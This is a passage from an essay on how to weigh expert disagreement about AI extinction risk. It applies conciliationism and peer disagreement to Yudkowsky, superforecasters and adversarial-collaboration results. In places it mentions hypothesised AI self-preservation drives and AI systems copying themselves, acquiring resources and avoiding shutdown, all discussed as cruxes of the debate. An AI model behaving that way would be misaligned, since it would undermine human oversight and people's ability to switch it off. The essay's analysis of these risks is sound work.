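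In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that this refutes conciliationism in its general form. He proposes a partly conciliatory view, on which you give ground about many matters but not about disagreement itself. To answer the worry that this exception is special pleading, Elga compares the view to a consumer magazine that always ranks itself first among consumer magazines. The editors have to rank it first, because they can't consistently recommend one toaster while telling readers to trust a rival magazine that recommends another.

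Christensen grants that the exemption isn't arbitrary, but he can't see how anyone could be certain of it. He would have reached it by the same fallible thinking he uses on other philosophical questions, and philosophers he considers better than himself reject it. He also notes that the argument would count against other views. Suppose you think about something for ten minutes, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought about it long and hard and unanimously disagree. Surely you should become less confident. But people could dispute that rule too, so it faces the same charge, as does Kelly's total evidence view.

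Christensen's own solution is that standards of rationality can conflict. You should respond to evidence that you have made a mistake, and you should believe what you think is reasonable to believe. When the evidence of a mistake concerns these standards, you may be unable to satisfy both. He admits that this is uncomfortable, but he thinks the alternative is worse. A doctor who realises that she is badly short of sleep, and that many well-rested colleagues reject her diagnosis, should become less confident in it, whatever philosophers think of the principle.

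Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, doubts that any reply can work. Some of the conciliationists' peers will almost certainly reject any reply they offer, and conciliationism then requires them to suspend judgment on it. Dixon concedes that this doesn't make conciliationism false, but he concludes that nobody can rationally believe it while the disagreement lasts, which will probably be forever, and that conciliationists should give it up. Justin is more hopeful. He separates conciliationism from the broader question of whether evidence of your own unreliability should change your beliefs about the world. Such evidence can come from being drugged or tired as well as from disagreement. He considers the broader question open, but thinks that conciliationism likely follows if the answer is yes.

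People with an extreme p(doom) shouldn't take much comfort from this, since someone can doubt conciliationism without being confident in steadfastness. Someone at 95% whose peer is at 0.1% would move to 47.6% by splitting the difference. If they think splitting the difference and staying at 95% are equally likely to be the right response, and weight the two answers accordingly, they end up at about 71%.

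### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Writers on AI often start from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people have the same prior probabilities and update them perfectly on the evidence each receives. If their credences in some claim are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on), those credences must be equal.

Aumann's theorem implies that when two honest people with the same priors can't agree, at least one of them is making a mistake, but it doesn't show which one. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem, but in *Against Modest Epistemology*, a chapter of his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he denies that imperfect people should therefore set their own judgment aside. If he were designing a mind that he expected to have flaws, he would have it spend most of its time thinking about the world, and some of its time using the same flawed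 reasoning to understand and correct itself. This is roughly the opposite of Lewis's advice.

Yudkowsky still gives other people's opinions a good deal of weight. Elsewhere in the book he defers to the prices of heavily traded shares, because anyone who spotted an error could make money by correcting it. He defers much less where nobody gains from being right. A conciliationist could accept this method, since you can examine a field's incentives without relying on your own view of the disputed question.

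On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to judge the arguments for themselves, and they treat the division among experts as a sign that the field is immature. But that immaturity is also a reason to doubt their own conclusion. In a field without settled methods, people will often feel sure and be wrong, so anyone with a p(doom) above 95% should be able to explain why they are an exception.

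Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an explanation in a reply to a blogger who writes about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog. In a 2025 review of the book, Bentham's Bulldog had put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. The review gave humanity five ways to escape: a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods work if it doesn't, 60% that people shut the AI down after a near miss, and 20% that it couldn't defeat us anyway. Multiplying the chances that each of these fails gives

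$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026.$$

Harms separates the truth of the doom claim from the confidence of the book's authors. A reader can find their argument broadly right without sharing their near certainty, which Harms says comes from years of trying to find solutions and failing. Other people can treat those failures as evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the authors were to succeed. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a workable solution exists. Their failure should lower your estimate to 44% if they had a 20% chance of finding an existing solution by now, or to 17% if they had an 80% chance.

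Harms also thinks that Bentham's Bulldog should be less optimistic by the blogger's own standards. The result is sensitive to small changes. Lowering each of the three most likely escapes by ten percentage points raises it from 2.6% to 5.8%. It would be hard to defend 70% over 60% at any of those steps against a peer who had thought about it just as carefully.

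## Whether Yudkowsky and the skeptics are epistemic peers

A conciliationist can keep an extreme p(doom) by denying that the people who disagree are peers. Elga thinks such denials are normal in heated controversies and often reasonable.

### Linked disagreements

In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, Beth's other apparent mistakes give her reason to think Beth is less likely to be right about it. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, however clever and well informed she thinks Beth is. If Ann thinks Beth is wrong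 often enough, Beth's disagreement should even make her more confident.

Elga doesn't discuss AI, but the dispute over doom also involves linked questions, such as whether AI systems will have goals of their own and whether people can switch them off. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers to these questions tended to go together. Experts who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that has drives toward self-preservation and that people may not be able to control. If experts in either group reasoned as Ann does, they would conclude that those in the other group were wrong about most of the linked questions, and so weren't their peers.

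This seems to let each camp listen only to itself. Elga replies that Ann should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind, and that people who disagree about only a few linked questions must still give each other's views significant weight. But a critic can object that Ann can't assume she is right about the linked questions, because Beth disputes those too. On this view, Ann should treat the whole cluster as one large question and ask who is more likely to be right about it. Elga answers that if Ann sets aside the whole cluster, she loses so much of her moral outlook that she can't form a definite opinion of Beth's judgment.

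Elga's answer is less convincing for AI. He applies it only where people have no common ground from which to assess each other, and doomers and skeptics have plenty. In a 2023 project that brought the two camps together, both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Even after setting aside the disputed cluster, they can compare how well each side understands the technology and how accurate its earlier predictions were. They may still disagree about which abilities matter, since someone who thinks only theory can reveal the danger won't give much weight to a skeptic's forecasting record.

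### When both answers look absurd

Suppose you and a friend are dividing the bill for a modest dinner. You get $28 each and your friend gets $280. Under Elga's rule, you can favour your own answer because, before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right if your friend's answer struck you as insane. But suppose your friend finds $28 just as insane, and in past disagreements like this each of you has been wrong about half the time. Then you should think your friend is equally likely to be right.

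The dispute over doom is more like the second case, since people on each side often find the other side's figure absurd. That reaction is useful evidence only if one side's sense of absurdity has proved more reliable. Diners also know roughly what a meal costs, but people estimating p(doom) have no comparable reference point.

Yudkowsky recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness, once asked why he wasn't moving toward the views of the smart people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as humans) around 2050. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't consider them his epistemic peers. He has since explained that the term means people "so impressive you'll defer to them in your discipline" without hearing an argument.

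Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who largely takes Yudkowsky's side, objects that this describes a superior rather than a peer. He thinks peers should probably split the difference before they explain their reasoning, and afterwards each should judge the other's reasoning on its merits. He also thinks it is a mistake to deny that someone is a peer merely because they disagree.

Yudkowsky's definition is much more demanding than Elga's, on which a peer is someone as likely as you to be right if you disagree. The opinions of people who fail Yudkowsky's test can still deserve a lot of weight. Suppose you expect a critic to be right in a third of your disagreements, and treat doom as a yes-or-no question. Elga's rule then allows you to be about 67% confident that you are right. To be 95% confident, you would have to expect to be right in 19 out of 20 such disagreements, and your evidence for that would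 have to be independent of your case for doom.

### Track records

Yudkowsky thinks his record provides some of that evidence, because he declined to defer to people who expected AI to advance more slowly than it has. Mowshowitz agrees. He points out that in August 2021 Aschenbrenner still gave AGI-level systems only a 25% chance of arriving by 2070, and later shortened that timeline radically.

But Yudkowsky has also been badly wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) collects examples. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement discovering how to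 write an AI that could improve itself and trigger an intelligence explosion. He didn't expect this to take much computing power, but recent progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. That would make Yudkowsky a peer of other serious researchers, so his views would still deserve weight.

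Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that a mixed record is to be expected from someone developing new ideas, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would correct for this and still give his worldview significant weight. Ngo thinks deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that exact credences matter less.

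Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thought the credences matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to fund, because preventing a deadly pandemic is worth less if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. By his reasoning, a p(doom) of 50% halves the value of that work, and a p(doom) of 95% divides it by 20.

Garfinkel had admitted to cherry-picking the examples, and another commenter noted that the two clearest ones came from the start of Yudkowsky's career. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it. He narrowed his criticism of the predictions about sudden progress and said he might remove an example about how rational agents behave. He stood by his claim that Yudkowsky is biased toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. The nanotechnology case supports this claim, since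 it was also a confident forecast that a new technology would soon kill everyone. But a list of someone's worst predictions can't show whether they are wrong more often than other people.

Skeptics have made mistakes as well. Garfinkel notes that Hanson praised Cyc, a project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end. The best source for comparing larger groups is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, and 89 experts on various risks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they made forecasts alone and then joined groups of their own type. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which offered prizes for accurate forecasts about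 2024 and 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. According to a Longterm Wiki summary of the institute's results, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

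An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters were furthest off, and that their forecasts were still too low in the second year, while those of machine learning researchers had improved. AI has continued to advance rapidly in 2026, so later results are unlikely to make the superforecasters look better.

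This should count against the superforecasters' judgment of how fast AI will advance, but less against their judgment of doom, because people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about whether it will kill us. Superforecasters who now expect powerful AI sooner should probably raise their p(doom) for this century, but how much depends on what they think such systems would do. Events haven't yet tested what such systems would do, and humanity's survival through 2026 doesn't settle it, since most people with a high p(doom) expect catastrophe to come from systems more capable than today's.

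### Incentives and selection

People on both sides have financial and reputational reasons, apart from the evidence, to believe what they do. Garfinkel suggests that pioneers like Yudkowsky may grow attached to their theories, and that being first can be a sign of having reached a conclusion before the evidence supported it. LeCun has a similar reason for attachment, since he helped invent the technology that Yudkowsky thinks will kill us.

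People's conclusions are more informative when they go against their apparent interests. Hinton and Bengio helped build the same technology as LeCun but are much more worried about it. On the other side, Garfinkel thinks AI risk deserves extremely serious attention, yet in 2022 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits.

Selection can make a whole group agree even if nobody in it is dishonest. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, one commenter cited Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as another very capable person whose views are close to Yudkowsky's. Another replied that a person who didn't share those views would have been unlikely to get the job. AI companies probably have the opposite selection effect, because someone who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone is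 less likely to want to help build it.

In Field's survey, safety researchers and industry professionals rated whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a five-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57. Selection could explain this gap, since people may have chosen their jobs because of their views, but they may also have acquired their views at work. In either case, colleagues who agree haven't reached their opinions independently.

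### Familiarity with the arguments

Doomers sometimes say that skeptics haven't engaged with the case for doom, and Field's results give this some support. Of the experts surveyed, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among experts who knew at least fairly well what scalable oversight is (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

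Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the survey can't establish this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine learning papers, and about 10% responded. Only 9% of the respondents, or about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so knowledge of the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

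Even a strong correlation between familiarity with AI safety and worry about AI wouldn't show who is right. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may come first. Knowing a field's vocabulary also doesn't make its claims true, as astrologers' knowledge of astrology shows. Skeptics could likewise complain about the safety researchers, who knew somewhat less than other respondents about the more difficult machine learning concepts.

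A better test is to have skeptics study the case for doom and see whether they change their minds. Field had participants read one of four short articles, and their views hardly changed. But reading a short article is a weak test, and the Forecasting Research Institute had already tried a much more thorough one.

### Eight weeks of discussion

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts barely changed each other's minds about AI. Some readers suspected the participants hadn't had enough time to understand the arguments. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

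The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. It found the concerned experts through referrals from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and talked online and by video call. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well. These were their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100:

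| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Some of this movement came from events outside the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. If the two groups had treated each other as peers and given their original estimates equal weight, they would have ended up much closer together, at around 12.6% using a simple average or 1.8% using the geometric mean of the odds. Instead, the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the skeptics'.

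The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so they don't represent experts in general. But their example makes it hard to believe that skeptics would generally change their minds if they understood the arguments.

Disagreement about the near future doesn't explain the gap either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

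The groups were much closer about the distant future. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median skeptic a 30% chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Part of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore a disagreement about timing.

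In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. About two-thirds of the basic disagreements on existential risk were about what causes what or what will happen, while 19% were about current facts and 11% were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Podcast guests may not give all their reasons, but these results fit what happened in the adversarial collaboration.

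One explanation is that the two sides share most of their evidence but started with different priors, the probabilities they would assign before seeing it. Bayes' rule shows why sharing more evidence might not help. Write $D$ for doom and $E$ for a new piece of evidence:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)}.$$

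Suppose one person starts with a 25% probability of doom and another with 0.1%, and both think a new finding is three times as likely if doom is coming. The first rises to 50% and the second to about 0.3%. They saw the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, but the first person's odds are still 333 times the second's. Very strong evidence would bring their percentages together. If the finding were 100,000 times as likely if doom is coming, both would end up above 99%, but nobody has evidence that strong about AI.

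Rosenberg and colleagues describe starting points that could produce such a gap. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to die out suddenly. The concerned participants were thinking of the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons are relevant, and neither is clearly the better guide. If either side dismisses the other for choosing the wrong comparison, it is relying on a disputed judgment.

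Neither side has the record, knowledge or freedom from bias to justify expecting to be right in 19 out of 20 disagreements about doom, so they are close enough to peers for the disagreement to matter. The participants, however, mostly considered the opinions of their own side. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether people in their own camp would change their minds.
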